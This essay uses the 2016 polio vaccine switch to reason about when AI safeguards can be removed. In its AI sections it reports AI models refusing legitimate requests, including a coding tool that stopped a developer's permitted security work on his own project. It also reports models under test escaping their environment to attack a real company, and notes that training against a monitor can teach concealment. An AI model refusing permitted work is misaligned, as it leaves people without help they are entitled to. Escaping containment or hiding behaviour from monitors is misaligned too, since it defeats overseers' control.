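# Retiring a safeguard after a threat is declared gone: the 2016 polio vaccine switch as a precedent for AI safeguards

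## The polio vaccine switch and the question it raises for AI

In April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced a polio vaccine that protected children against three types of poliovirus with one that protected against two. Public health workers call this the switch. The new vaccine left out the part aimed at type 2. Nobody had found wild (naturally occurring) type 2 poliovirus since 1999, but the type 2 part of the vaccine was still paralysing children every year. *OPV Cessation*, a public account by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), which ran the switch, gives this as the reason for removing the type 2 part.

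Early reviews judged the switch a success, including Sutter's *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, which he wrote while working on polio at the World Health Organization (WHO). Outbreaks of type 2 virus descended from the vaccine then grew, and paralysed about ten times as many children as they had over a similar period before the switch. Molodecky and Sutter (2024) called the switch a failure in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, a review that the polio programme commissioned.

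The switch is an unusually well-documented case of retiring a safeguard, which means deliberately removing a protective measure because the people in charge judge that the threat it was built for is gone or small. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have put safeguards on their systems and will sometimes want to remove them. What would they need to know first, and what should they keep ready in case they are wrong? The polio switch offers one worked example, though understanding it requires some biology.

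### Three viruses and two kinds of vaccine

Poliovirus comes in three types, and immunity to one gives no protection against the other two, according to WHO's *Poliomyelitis* (2025). A vaccine therefore needs a separate component for each type, so a health programme can drop one component and keep the rest. The virus multiplies in the gut and spreads through stool, most easily where sanitation is poor. It causes paralysis only when it reaches the central nervous system, which is rare. Molodecky and Sutter put the rate of paralysis at about one in 200 infections for type 1 and one in 2,000 for type 2. One child paralysed by type 2 may therefore mean that about 2,000 people have been infected, nearly all of them unnoticed.

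The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. For several weeks after a child swallows the drops, the vaccine virus multiplies in the intestine much as wild virus would, and the child develops immunity in the gut, where it matters most for stopping the spread. The child also sheds vaccine virus, which infects people nearby and makes some of them immune without being vaccinated themselves. A dose costs 15 to 20 US cents and needs no syringe, so campaigns can deliver it quickly and in places with few health services. WHO credits the eradication effort with a fall of more than 99% in polio cases since 1988, from an estimated 350,000 a year.

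The same ability to multiply causes the drawback, because the virus mutates as it multiplies and can lose the changes that make it harmless. Occasionally it regains its power to paralyse within a single vaccinated person or a close contact. This is called vaccine-associated paralysis, and WHO estimates roughly one case per 2.7 million doses. The virus can also change more slowly. Where few children are immune, it can spread from one unvaccinated child to the next, often for 12 to 18 months, until it behaves like wild virus again and causes a vaccine-derived outbreak. Specialists call it seeding when use of the live vaccine starts such a lineage. In a well-vaccinated town the vaccine virus soon runs out of people to infect, so the danger is in poorly vaccinated places, which also need the vaccine most.

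GPEI attributes over 90% of vaccine-derived cases to type 2, along with up to 38% of vaccine-associated paralysis, about 200 children a year. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015), a progress report published nine months before the switch, found that more than 97% of the 686 people paralysed in outbreaks of circulating vaccine-derived virus since 2006 had type 2.

Inactivated vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed in 1955, is injected by a trained health worker. It contains killed virus of all three types, so it can neither paralyse anyone nor start an outbreak. It produces antibodies in the blood that keep the virus from reaching the nervous system, but it does little in the gut, so a child who has had only the injection can still catch poliovirus, carry it without symptoms and pass it on. This happened on a national scale in Israel shortly before the switch. Coverage with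 inactivated vaccine there was high, but the country had not used the oral vaccine since 2004. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* describes how wild type 1 virus from abroad then circulated silently and was detected in sewage samples.

So the oral vaccine protects the child and also hinders the virus from spreading to other children, while the inactivated vaccine does only the first well. That is why health authorities use oral vaccine whenever they need to stop an outbreak, even in countries that otherwise rely on injections.

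In 2016, countries replaced the trivalent oral vaccine, which contains live virus of types 1, 2 and 3, with the bivalent oral vaccine, which lacks type 2. Programmes also hold oral vaccines against type 2 alone for use in outbreaks. The older one is called mOPV2. The newer one, nOPV2, gives comparable protection and is genetically much more stable. Countries began using it in March 2021, according to GPEI's *Oral polio vaccine*.

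### Who decided, and when

The main dates are these:

- **1999:** Wild type 2 virus turns up for the last time, in Aligarh in northern India.
- **26 May 2015:** The World Health Assembly endorses withdrawal in April 2016.
- **20 September 2015:** A certification commission concludes that wild type 2 no longer exists anywhere.
- **20 October 2015:** WHO's expert group on immunization confirms the dates.
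- **17 April to 1 May 2016:** Countries make the switch.

In May 2015, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, gave the plan political backing. Its resolution, *Poliomyelitis* (2015), urges governments to draw up national withdrawal plans, license the bivalent vaccine and destroy any remaining trivalent vaccine. The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), an independent panel that advises WHO, was responsible for the technical judgement. SAGE had recommended in 2012 that every country add at least one dose of inactivated vaccine to its routine schedule, and in 2015 it reviewed the preparations and made the final decision on the date. Once SAGE had confirmed the dates, the decision would be "irrevocable", according to *Regional Polio Meeting* (2015), a report from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO).

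The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication reviewed documents from member states and evidence from polio laboratories and surveillance systems, then ruled on wild type 2 virus, according to GPEI's *Global eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 declared* (2015). The ruling did not cover type 2 virus descended from the vaccine, which everyone involved knew still existed.

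GPEI ran the operation. It is a partnership of WHO, the UN children's fund UNICEF, Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Gates Foundation and the vaccine alliance Gavi. It chose the two-week window, which SAGE then endorsed unanimously, and each government picked its own day. Although immunization programmes had been using about 2 billion doses of trivalent vaccine a year, the switch worked logistically. Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*, report that 98% of the 155 countries and territories had stopped using the trivalent vaccine by 1 May and all of them by 12 May.

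### Safeguards on AI systems

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm. The systems discussed here are general-purpose. They can write text and computer code, answer expert questions in science and, when a developer connects them to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Developers build some safeguards into a system through training. Others operate outside the system, and a developer can remove them without changing the system itself.

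A filter on weapons-related requests is an outer safeguard of this kind. Typically, a separate program reads a user's request and the AI system's pending answer, and blocks the exchange if it looks like help with, for example, growing a dangerous pathogen. Concern about such help is recent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

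Access limits control who can use a capability without changing the capability itself. An AI system that is good at finding software flaws can help both a hospital's security team and a gang trying to extort the hospital. A developer can check who its customers are, give the security team the full capability and offer everyone else a restricted version.

Another safeguard, human approval, applies to actions. If an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) prepares a bank transfer or a command that deletes files, it has to wait until a person agrees.

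None of these safeguards has to be removed all at once. A developer can loosen the filter so that it blocks only the most obvious cases, lengthen the list of approved customers, or let the agent make small payments without asking. The polio switch was also partial, since it removed one of the vaccine's three components. But it needed the cooperation of 155 governments, while a company can loosen a filter on its own servers by itself. Bengio and colleagues observe that most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

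### Four reasons for removing a safeguard

People who want to remove a safeguard may have quite different things in mind, and the word "unnecessary" covers several of them.

One reason to retire a safeguard is that the threat may have gone. Smallpox vaccination ended for this reason, and wild type 2 polio looked like another such case. An AI example would be a filter that blocks help with attacking a particular software flaw, which protects nothing once nobody runs the faulty version. Only evidence about the threat matters here, regardless of how well the safeguard worked.

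Or another defence may have taken over. Suppose that every company selling synthetic DNA reliably screened its orders for dangerous sequences. An AI developer might then argue for a looser filter on biology questions, because an attacker who got good advice would still be unable to buy the material. The threat would be as real as before, so the argument holds only if the replacement does the same job as the old safeguard and is in place everywhere the old one was.

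A third possibility is that the safeguard was never needed. This is a serious possibility for AI, though it would be absurd for polio, which caused hundreds of thousands of cases a year before the eradication campaign. The companies that Bengio and colleagues describe acted because they could not rule out a danger. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the danger existed. Better tests might show that a model gives a novice no real help with a weapon. Removing the filter would then correct an overestimate, and it would be misleading to say that a threat had passed. The two situations are easy to confuse because there are no incidents whether a safeguard works or was never needed.

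Finally, people may retire a safeguard because it is too burdensome or does too much harm. An employee who has to approve several hundred of an agent's actions a day will ask for fewer prompts, and may well be right to, but the agent has not become any safer. Whoever grants the request accepts some risk in return for speed. Many polio-free industrialised countries have moved to inactivated vaccine because, according to WHO, they consider paralysis from the oral vaccine a greater risk than wild virus arriving from abroad. Such a comparison can favour removing a safeguard even when both risks are above zero.

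GPEI justified the switch with a mix of the first two reasons. It argued in September 2015 that, with wild type 2 gone, the vaccine was the only remaining cause of type 2 paralysis, and it expected the burden of disease from type 2 vaccine viruses to fall to zero after the withdrawal. Yet in the same announcement it called for inactivated vaccine in all routine programmes to maintain immunity to type 2, because vaccine-derived strains might already be circulating or might emerge from the last doses of trivalent vaccine. GPEI was therefore claiming that the wild virus was extinct and that inactivated vaccine, backed by a stockpile of mOPV2, would contain the vaccine-derived virus until it died out too.

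A decision can rest on two reasons, but each needs its own evidence, and certification supplied evidence only for the extinction of the wild virus. The other reason was weaker from the start, because the inactivated vaccine could do only one of the oral vaccine's two jobs. Children born after April 2016 would get some protection from paralysis if the injection reached them, but very little gut immunity to type 2, so a surviving strain would spread more easily with each new birth cohort. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* acknowledged this in July 2015, citing the Israeli case as evidence that the injection alone might not stop transmission.

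It was also not settled how firmly the withdrawal depended on the replacement. The World Health Assembly had asked countries to finish introducing inactivated vaccine "optimally before" the switch, which expressed a preference. Four months later, GPEI listed the same step among the criteria that had to be met. By October, SAGE knew that manufacturers were behind. GPEI's *SAGE confirms global polio vaccine switch date as April 2016* (2015) reports that SAGE expected some low-risk countries to receive their doses late and confirmed the date at the same meeting.

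## When a safeguard causes harm of its own

GPEI's first argument for the switch was that the vaccine itself was paralysing children. A safeguard's residual risk is the harm it causes, or may cause, while it is in use. That harm can be the same kind that the threat causes or a different kind. Neither kind includes the money, time and convenience that people give up for the safeguard.

A safeguard can cost money, cause a different kind of harm from the one it is meant to prevent, or cause that same harm. Controlled burning does all three. Foresters light small fires so that a later wildfire will have less to burn. They have to pay the crew, the smoke makes some people with asthma ill, and occasionally a controlled burn escapes and becomes a wildfire.

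A safeguard's harm is easier to weigh when it is the same kind of harm the safeguard prevents. A forest service can count the houses destroyed by controlled burns that escape and the houses that burning saves, and stop burning if it destroys more than it saves. To weigh houses against asthma attacks or wages, it must first decide how much each is worth relative to the other, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

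### The only remaining source of the disease

The type 2 vaccine caused the same kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Once the wild type 2 virus was gone, the vaccine was the only remaining cause of type 2 paralysis. It also accounted for the great majority of vaccine-derived outbreak cases.

The type 2 vaccine was the source of type 2 outbreaks, but it was also the main protection against them because it made children immune. Any vaccine-derived virus already spreading when countries stopped using the vaccine was still there afterward, whereas no more controlled burns can escape once foresters stop setting them.

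PAHO's *Preparing for the withdrawal of all oral polio vaccines (OPVs)* (2015), a set of questions and answers for health officials, gives several reasons why the programme waited 17 years after the last wild type 2 case. Until recently, wild virus had caused the vast majority of polio and taken most of the attention. Laboratories had only lately become good enough to show how much paralysis the vaccine-derived outbreaks caused. The bivalent vaccine, which was needed to drop type 2 and keep the other types, had been available for only a few years. Doctors had recognised vaccine-associated paralysis since the early 1960s, according to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Polioviruses* (Diop, Burns and colleagues, 2015). The danger mattered more by 2015 because there was so little wild polio left to compare it with.

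The type 2 component also weakened children's immune response to types 1 and 3. Every trivalent dose therefore gave slightly worse protection than a bivalent dose against the wild viruses that the programme was still fighting.

People who argued for withdrawal in 2015 could fairly say that the harm of keeping the trivalent vaccine would grow. Vaccination campaigns had been using the bivalent vaccine widely, and *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine*, a 2018 paper, names the resulting decline in type 2 immunity as one reason why type 2 dominated the vaccine-derived outbreaks. Molodecky and Sutter add that such outbreaks were likely to increase as countries ran fewer preventive campaigns.

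### How many children a year?

Laboratories can trace the cases in an outbreak to one viral lineage. Vaccine-associated paralysis occurs in single children in scattered places, so researchers have to estimate how common it is, and the published estimates conflict.

GPEI attributes about 200 cases a year, and up to 38% of the total, to type 2. These figures do not fit Molodecky and Sutter's total of 200 to 400 cases a year for all three types, because 38% of that would be only about 75 to 150 cases. The share is less in doubt, since PAHO and *The risk of type 2 oral polio vaccine use*, a 2017 paper, both give 40%.

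Much of the disagreement seems to go back to a 2014 article in which Platt, Estívariz and Sutter estimated the worldwide total in two ways. They got 4.7 cases per million births, or 498 a year, using risk estimates from all countries, and 3.8 per million, or 399 a year, using only the countries that still used the oral vaccine. The 2025 review *Advances and challenges in poliomyelitis vaccines* repeats both results. GPEI's 200 is close to 38% of the larger total, and the upper end of Molodecky and Sutter's range matches the smaller one. The lower end of their range, 200, is below the range of either estimate.

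| Estimate | Vaccine-associated paralysis a year, all types | Type 2 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPEI | not given | about 200 |
| Molodecky and Sutter | 200–400 | 76–152 (at 38%) |
| Platt and colleagues, all countries | 498 (range 255–1,018) | 189 (97–387, at 38%) |
| Platt and colleagues, countries using the oral vaccine | 399 (range 306–490) | 152 (116–186, at 38%) |

The last row is probably the best guide to the 2015 decision, because the switch applied only to countries that still used the oral vaccine. A cruder calculation gives a much higher figure. At WHO's rate of one case per 2.7 million doses, 2 billion doses a year would cause about 740 cases of all types, although some of those doses will have been wasted.

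In *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication*, Modlin, Bandyopadhyay and Sutter (2021) estimate that the withdrawal and the new injections together cut vaccine-associated paralysis by about 60%, or 150 to 300 cases a year. That is more than type 2's share, so the injections must have prevented some of the paralysis that types 1 and 3 would have caused.

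### A simple rule, and what it leaves out

One simple rule is to withdraw a safeguard when the harm it does in a year exceeds the chance that the threat returns in that year, multiplied by the damage the threat would then do:

H > p × D

Here H is the yearly harm of keeping the safeguard, p is the yearly chance that the threat returns, and D is the damage if it does. Polio planners had more elaborate models, but Molodecky and Sutter describe the thinking of the time in nearly these terms, saying that the type 2 vaccine "appeared to do more harm than good".

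The figures available around 2015 are good enough to try out the rule. Vaccine-associated paralysis from type 2 affected about 150 children a year. Outbreaks paralysed about 50 more a year, based on the 318 cases Molodecky and Sutter counted between January 2010 and April 2016. H is therefore about 200 paralysed children a year, or between 125 and 250 using the other estimates.

Suppose first that the threat is wild type 2 virus, which could return only through something like a laboratory accident. Even if the chance of that were as high as one in 100 a year, withdrawing the vaccine would be right unless the escaped virus paralysed more than 20,000 children. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would have to paralyse more than 200,000, which is over half of the world's polio cases of all types in 1988. The estimates of vaccine-associated paralysis conflict, but not by enough to matter here,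 and the case for withdrawal looks overwhelming.

The argument for withdrawal looks much weaker if the threat is type 2 virus of any origin. The planners knew that vaccine-derived outbreaks could follow the switch, and they were assembling a stockpile of 500 million doses of mOPV2 for them. That puts p near 1. Withdrawal is then justified only if the outbreaks paralyse fewer than about 200 children a year, and it now matters whether the true figure is 125 or 250. Over the eight years after the switch, the outbreaks paralysed an average of more than 400 children a year. The argument seemed strong mostly because it compared the vaccine's harm with that of the wild virus, when vaccine-derived virus was the likelier danger.

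Even when applied to the right threat, the rule has a serious flaw, because it treats D as fixed. The damage type 2 virus can do grows with each year since the withdrawal, as more children are born who never received the type 2 oral vaccine. In a made-up example, a safeguard injures 40 people a year. If its users remove it, the threat has a 10% chance of returning in any year, and would injure 100 people if it returned in the first year, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and so on. The expected damage in the first year is 10 injuries, far below 40, so under the rule they should remove the safeguard. Over ten years, however, removing it would injure 550 people on average, compared with 400 if they kept it.

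The result reverses again if the chance of return falls quickly. If it halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the expected damage over the ten years is only about 40 people harmed, a tenth of the harm of keeping the safeguard. The decision therefore depends on how fast the chance of return falls compared with how fast the damage from a return grows, and the first year's figures are almost no help in judging this.

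The planners of the switch knew it carried a risk. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* expected the withdrawal to eliminate vaccine-derived type 2 virus in the long term, but warned that outbreaks could follow as immunity fell. The planners were betting that the remaining virus would die out before immunity fell too low to prevent outbreaks. Modlin and colleagues note that the type 2 outbreaks then exceeded what the models had predicted.

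The rule also assumes that the response to a returning threat is harmless. In polio, the response was more live type 2 vaccine, which can start new lineages of vaccine-derived virus. *The risk of type 2 oral polio vaccine use* warned about this a year after the switch and noted that live vaccine viruses had spread widely after vaccination gaps of only one to three years. Responding to an outbreak could therefore bring back the harm that the withdrawal was supposed to end, in a population with less immunity than before.

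### Harmless requests that AI systems refuse

Most of the known problems caused by AI safeguards are either inconveniences or harms of a different kind from those the safeguards are meant to prevent. If a filter on dangerous biology blocks a plant scientist's innocent question, the scientist may lose an hour. If many such refusals delay a remedy for a crop disease, farmers lose harvests, which is real harm but of a different kind from an epidemic that somebody started with an AI system's help.

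Researchers measure wrongful refusals by sending AI models harmless requests that may look suspicious, and the results depend heavily on which requests they use. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that contain alarming words, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set that is harder to tell from harmful requests. Developers have evidently dealt with the easy cases, such as a programmer who wants to "kill" a computer process, but not with the hard ones.

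Biology seems to be one of the harder fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on research requests at several levels of risk. At the lowest level, where every request was legitimate, the models refused 845 of 4,226 requests (20.0%) and only partly answered another 18.0%. Three models refused more than half of these requests. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of the harmless requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. The paper traces this pattern to four areas of biology that involve designing something. A safeguard that stops harmless work more often than borderline work is badly aimed, and its developer could probably reduce the harm without giving up any protection.

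These percentages are not comparable to the polio figures, because refusals have no unit of harm yet equivalent to a paralysed child. The researchers chose requests that were likely to be refused, so the rates do not show how often ordinary users meet a refusal. They also do not show what happens afterwards. Some people rephrase the question and get their answer a minute later, and others may give up on a project.

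### Defenders whom the filters block

The best-documented complaints about AI refusals come from computer security. Security researchers usually have to build a working attack to confirm that a flaw in a program is dangerous, and a criminal would ask an AI model for the same thing. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on refusals, Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, explains that it is almost impossible to tell whether a flaw matters without trying to reproduce it.

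Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give verified security professionals access to models with fewer automatic refusals. InternetUA reports complaints that even verified users can get a full answer one day and be refused the same request on another. People outside these programmes can run into the filters while doing ordinary work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for simple security holes in his own project. The tool found one that took a single line to fix, then stopped and referred him to the exemption programme. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on one's own systems, so the filter blocked work that the company permits. Cornelißen cautions that this is one man's experience, though the developer's post drew more than 500 votes on a popular technology forum.

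A refusal in the middle of an attack is more serious. In July 2026 intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff asked their usual commercial AI model to help investigate, but it refused, according to Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026). They turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anybody can download and run on their own machines. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported the change at the time. Bianco says that changing models delayed the response, and that most organisations could not have done it at such short notice. He works for Cisco, which sells security products, and he argues that security teams should keep a model at hand that will not refuse them.

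This comes close to the kind of harm that a filter on hacking requests exists to reduce, because a slower investigation can give an intruder more time to do damage. In principle, the damage prevented and the damage added could be counted together. But the filter withheld help from the defenders, whereas the polio vaccine supplied the virus. The size of the effect is unknown because Bianco doesn't report the length of the delay or any resulting loss.

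Defenders blocked by the filter can use GLM-5.2 instead, which limits the harm, but attackers can download the same model, which also limits the filter's benefit. Bianco concludes only that the restrictions burden defenders while attackers escape them. That complaint is fair when a filter covers skills that open-weight models already have, but much weaker when the filtered model can do things that they cannot.

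### Is there an AI safeguard that causes what it guards against?

The nearest case is the Hugging Face break-in. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they got out of the test environment and attacked a real company. Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they decide on its safeguards, so a safety measure had resulted in a real cyberattack. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

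The parallel with the vaccine is imperfect, however. OpenAI described the incident as routine testing, with certain safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect what the models could do. A capability test informs the choice of safeguards but does not itself restrain a model. The incident supports keeping safeguards on at least as strongly as it supports worrying about the harm they do. It was also a single event, and better isolation of the test would address the cause, whereas the old type 2 vaccine could mutate however carefully the drops were given.

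Other possible examples are weaker. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, a security company's article from October 2026, suggests that a model's refusal to discuss a piece of code can be a sign that the code has a weakness. Training a model against its monitor can also teach the model to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. This effect is the most like the vaccine's, since the safeguard would be creating the hidden threat it was built to find. But nobody has a yearly count of victims for any of these, and there is little evidence that AI safeguards cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent.

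The most persuasive argument for the polio switch, that the safeguard had become the only source of the disease, does not currently apply to AI safeguards. Removing a biology filter means weighing lost work against a possible epidemic, and the simple rule cannot do this without a rate for converting hours of work into lives. Suppose a filter wastes 10,000 hours of researchers' time a year, and removing it would add a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The filter then saves ten lives a year on average, at 1,000 hours each, and most people would keep it. If the added chance were one in 10 million, each life saved would take a million hours of work, and many people would want at least a looser filter. The decision depends almost entirely on the added chance of an attack, which nobody can measure well.

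Harm from a safeguard often has a less drastic remedy than removal. When a filter wrongly refuses people the developer can identify, such as security teams, the developer can exempt them and keep the filter for everyone else, though the complaints from verified users show that this does not yet work reliably. Polio planners had no such option in 2016, because they could not give the type 2 oral vaccine only to the children it would not harm, and the more stable nOPV2 was still five years away.

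## What it takes to declare a threat gone

The decision to withdraw the type 2 vaccine depended on how likely type 2 polio was to return, which depended on whether it was gone. Health workers can't observe that a virus is absent, so they search for it and, if they find nothing, estimate how likely they would have been to find it if it were still there.

### Certifying the end of wild type 2

Polio programmes look for the virus mainly by looking for paralysed children. Doctors and village volunteers report every child under 15 whose limbs suddenly go weak, whatever they think the cause is. A health worker collects two stool samples at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the first symptoms, and a laboratory tests them for poliovirus. Nearly all of these children turn out to have some other illness, and programmes use those cases to check that the search is working. High-risk countries are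 expected to find at least two non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15, so if a district reports none, its health workers are probably missing cases.

Laboratories also test sewage, which can contain poliovirus even when nobody is paralysed. But sampling can leave out most of the population. In Nigeria between 2014 and 2016, only about 3% of the people in an average district lived near an active sampling site in any given month, according to *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026).

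The six members of the commission that ruled on wild type 2 poliovirus met in Bali in September 2015. WHO had asked all 194 member states when they last found the virus, and 189 replied. According to the meeting report (Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, 2015), the laboratory network had data for the other five (Italy, San Marino, Bolivia, Guatemala and Libya). Peru had the last wild type 2 case in the Americas in 1989, Afghanistan the last in the eastern Mediterranean region in 1997, Nigeria the last in Africa in 1998, and India the last in the world in October 1999. Since then, accredited laboratories had tested nearly 2 million suitable samples without finding the virus.

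Negative tests are good evidence that a virus is gone only if the tests can detect it. During the almost sixteen years in which laboratories found no wild type 2, they kept finding wild types 1 and 3, including in countries that had been free of polio until travellers brought it back. They also repeatedly found vaccine-derived viruses, most of them type 2. Laboratories that kept detecting such close relatives of wild type 2 are unlikely to have missed it for that long.

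The commission met with the stated purpose of declaring eradication after reviewing the evidence, and the switch could not go ahead without that declaration. A commission in that position is under some pressure to say yes, but the evidence here was strong enough that a more sceptical panel would very likely have reached the same conclusion.

However, the certificate covered only "indigenous wild poliovirus type 2". That same year, type 2 viruses descended from the vaccine caused outbreaks in Nigeria, Pakistan, Guinea, Myanmar and South Sudan (Diop, Asghar and colleagues, 2017, *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2 after Oral Poliovirus Vaccine Type 2 Withdrawal*). Once such a virus has regained its strength, it spreads as easily as the wild virus and paralyses the same share of the people it infects. Molodecky and Sutter complain that many people in the polio programme nevertheless treated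 it as a lesser danger. The commission evidently expected some confusion, since it asked WHO and GPEI for a clear statement so that the public would not misunderstand the declaration.

Nobody certified that vaccine-derived type 2 had gone. In Bali the commission confirmed a 2012 decision to wait until one or two years after the switch before considering whether certification was needed. A sensible argument for waiting is that as long as children were swallowing live type 2 vaccine, new lineages could start at any time, so a certificate of absence would have been out of date almost at once. The programme instead required that no persistent type 2 outbreak be under way, a rule that covered only known outbreaks.

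Seven months before the Bali meeting, Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* that countries could not safely stop using the oral vaccine against any type until they were sure transmission of that type had ended worldwide. They discussed silent spread of both wild and vaccine-derived virus. By that standard, the certificate covered only part of what the planners needed to know.

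### How long a silence has to last

Because type 2 virus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, it can spread for a long time unnoticed. If it infects N people, the chance that nobody is paralysed is

(1 − 1/2000)^N

After 2,000 type 2 infections, the chance of seeing no case of paralysis is about 37%. It falls to 5% only after about 6,000 infections. Type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, so the chance falls to 5% after about 600 infections. A type 2 outbreak can therefore grow ten times as large as a type 1 outbreak and still be equally likely to go unnoticed.

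Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the formula holds only if every infected person is at risk of paralysis and the programme finds every case. If a vaccine or an earlier infection protects half of the infected people from paralysis, and surveillance finds 80% of the remaining cases, then on average only one infection in 5,000 leads to a detected case. The chance of detecting no cases then falls to 5% only after about 15,000 infections, instead of 6,000.

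This matters for a withdrawal that relies on inactivated vaccine, because the injection prevents paralysis, which is the main sign of an outbreak. Molodecky and Sutter describe a type 2 outbreak in Egypt, where more than 95% of children receive their routine vaccines. It lasted about two years from 2020, and laboratories found the virus in sewage across the country, but it paralysed nobody. Without the sewage samples, Egypt would have appeared to have no polio.

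Researchers have to simulate how the virus spreads to estimate how long silent infections could continue after the last paralysed patient. Eichner and Dietz (1996) did this for a population of 200,000 in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*. After two years without a paralysed patient, the chance that silent infections were still going on could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% sure that the wild virus had died out locally, and after five years the chance that it was still spreading silently was between 0.1% and 1%.

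The Americas had already used a three-year period when the region was certified free of wild polio in 1994, and the simulations supported it. But the simulations assumed that every paralysed patient would be detected, as *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* points out. Kalkowska and colleagues found that the virus can circulate undetected for longer in some real populations. The worst case is a place where vaccination keeps immunity just below the level that would stop the virus, so that it neither dies out nor causes many cases. Kalkowska and colleagues gave north-western Nigeria as a place where vaccine-derived type 2 might spread this way if campaigns did not use enough trivalent vaccine.

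Wild type 2 had gone undetected for sixteen years, more than five times the three-year standard, which leaves plenty of room for imperfect surveillance. The mathematics and the laboratory record both support the conclusion that it was gone. But a year or two without detections before the switch was very weak evidence that a vaccine-derived lineage starting in 2014 or 2015 had died out.

### Nigeria's missing virus

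Nigeria had found no wild type 1 virus since July 2014 when WHO removed the country from the list of those where polio was endemic, on 25 September 2015, five days after the declaration on type 2. A modelling study using data up to March 2015 had estimated an 84% chance that the virus was gone. It also calculated that, if the virus was still there, surveillance would almost certainly find it by the end of that year. No case was found by then, but in July 2016 the virus turned up in Borno, a north-eastern state where armed conflict had kept health workers out of many areas. Its genes linked it weakly to a virus last found there in 2013, so it had probably been spreading undetected for years.

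Nightingale and colleagues later calculated how confident anyone should have been. They started from a 50% chance that the virus had gone, then estimated how likely surveillance was to detect it in a given month if it was still present. Between 2014 and 2016 the answer was only 5% to 9%. If s is that monthly chance and n is the number of silent months, and if one ignores the small risk of the virus arriving from abroad, the probability that it has gone is

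1 / (1 + (1 − s)^n)

With s at 7%, a single silent month raises the probability that the virus is gone from 50% to 52%. After 23 silent months it reaches 84%, close to the 85% from Nightingale and colleagues' full model. Reaching 95% would take 41 months. An estimate of 85% still leaves about a one-in-seven chance that the virus is present, as it was in Nigeria.

Nightingale and colleagues found that the result depends substantially on the starting probability of 50%, which is a judgement, and on the lowest infection rate that surveillance is required to detect. When they raised that rate from one per 100,000 children in a district to one per 10,000, the model's estimated probability that the virus was gone was high by mid-2015, a year before the virus reappeared.

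They also treated paralysis surveillance and sewage testing as independent, which may make the combination look better than it is. A conflict that keeps out the people who look for paralysed children is likely to keep out sewage collectors too. The usual quality checks did not reveal the problem either. In the vast majority of Nigerian districts, reports of paralysis were well above the target while the virus circulated undetected in Borno.

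The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication now asks for more than a count of negative tests. Its *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2025) proposes that regions already free of wild poliovirus type 1 supply data showing that they would have detected the virus if it had been circulating. The commission also concluded that it could not certify eradication before 2029, even if the last two affected countries stopped transmission by the end of 2026.

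### The outbreaks nobody had noticed

When countries stopped using the type 2 vaccine in April 2016, several vaccine-derived type 2 lineages were already spreading undetected. Molodecky and Sutter list six countries that had them, with estimates of when each lineage began.

| Country | Estimated start | First detection | Genetic changes from the vaccine virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | March 2014 | June 2019 | 64 |
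| Somalia | September 2014 | October 2017 | 38 |
| Syria | May 2015 | March 2017 | 22 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | November 2015 | February 2017 | 15 |
| Nigeria | November 2015 | October 2016 | 12 |
| Pakistan | December 2015 | October 2016 | 10 |

Elsewhere, the same evaluation gives the number of silent lineages as seven, without explaining the difference. According to its dates, the lineages in the Philippines, Somalia and Syria already existed when the commission met in Bali.

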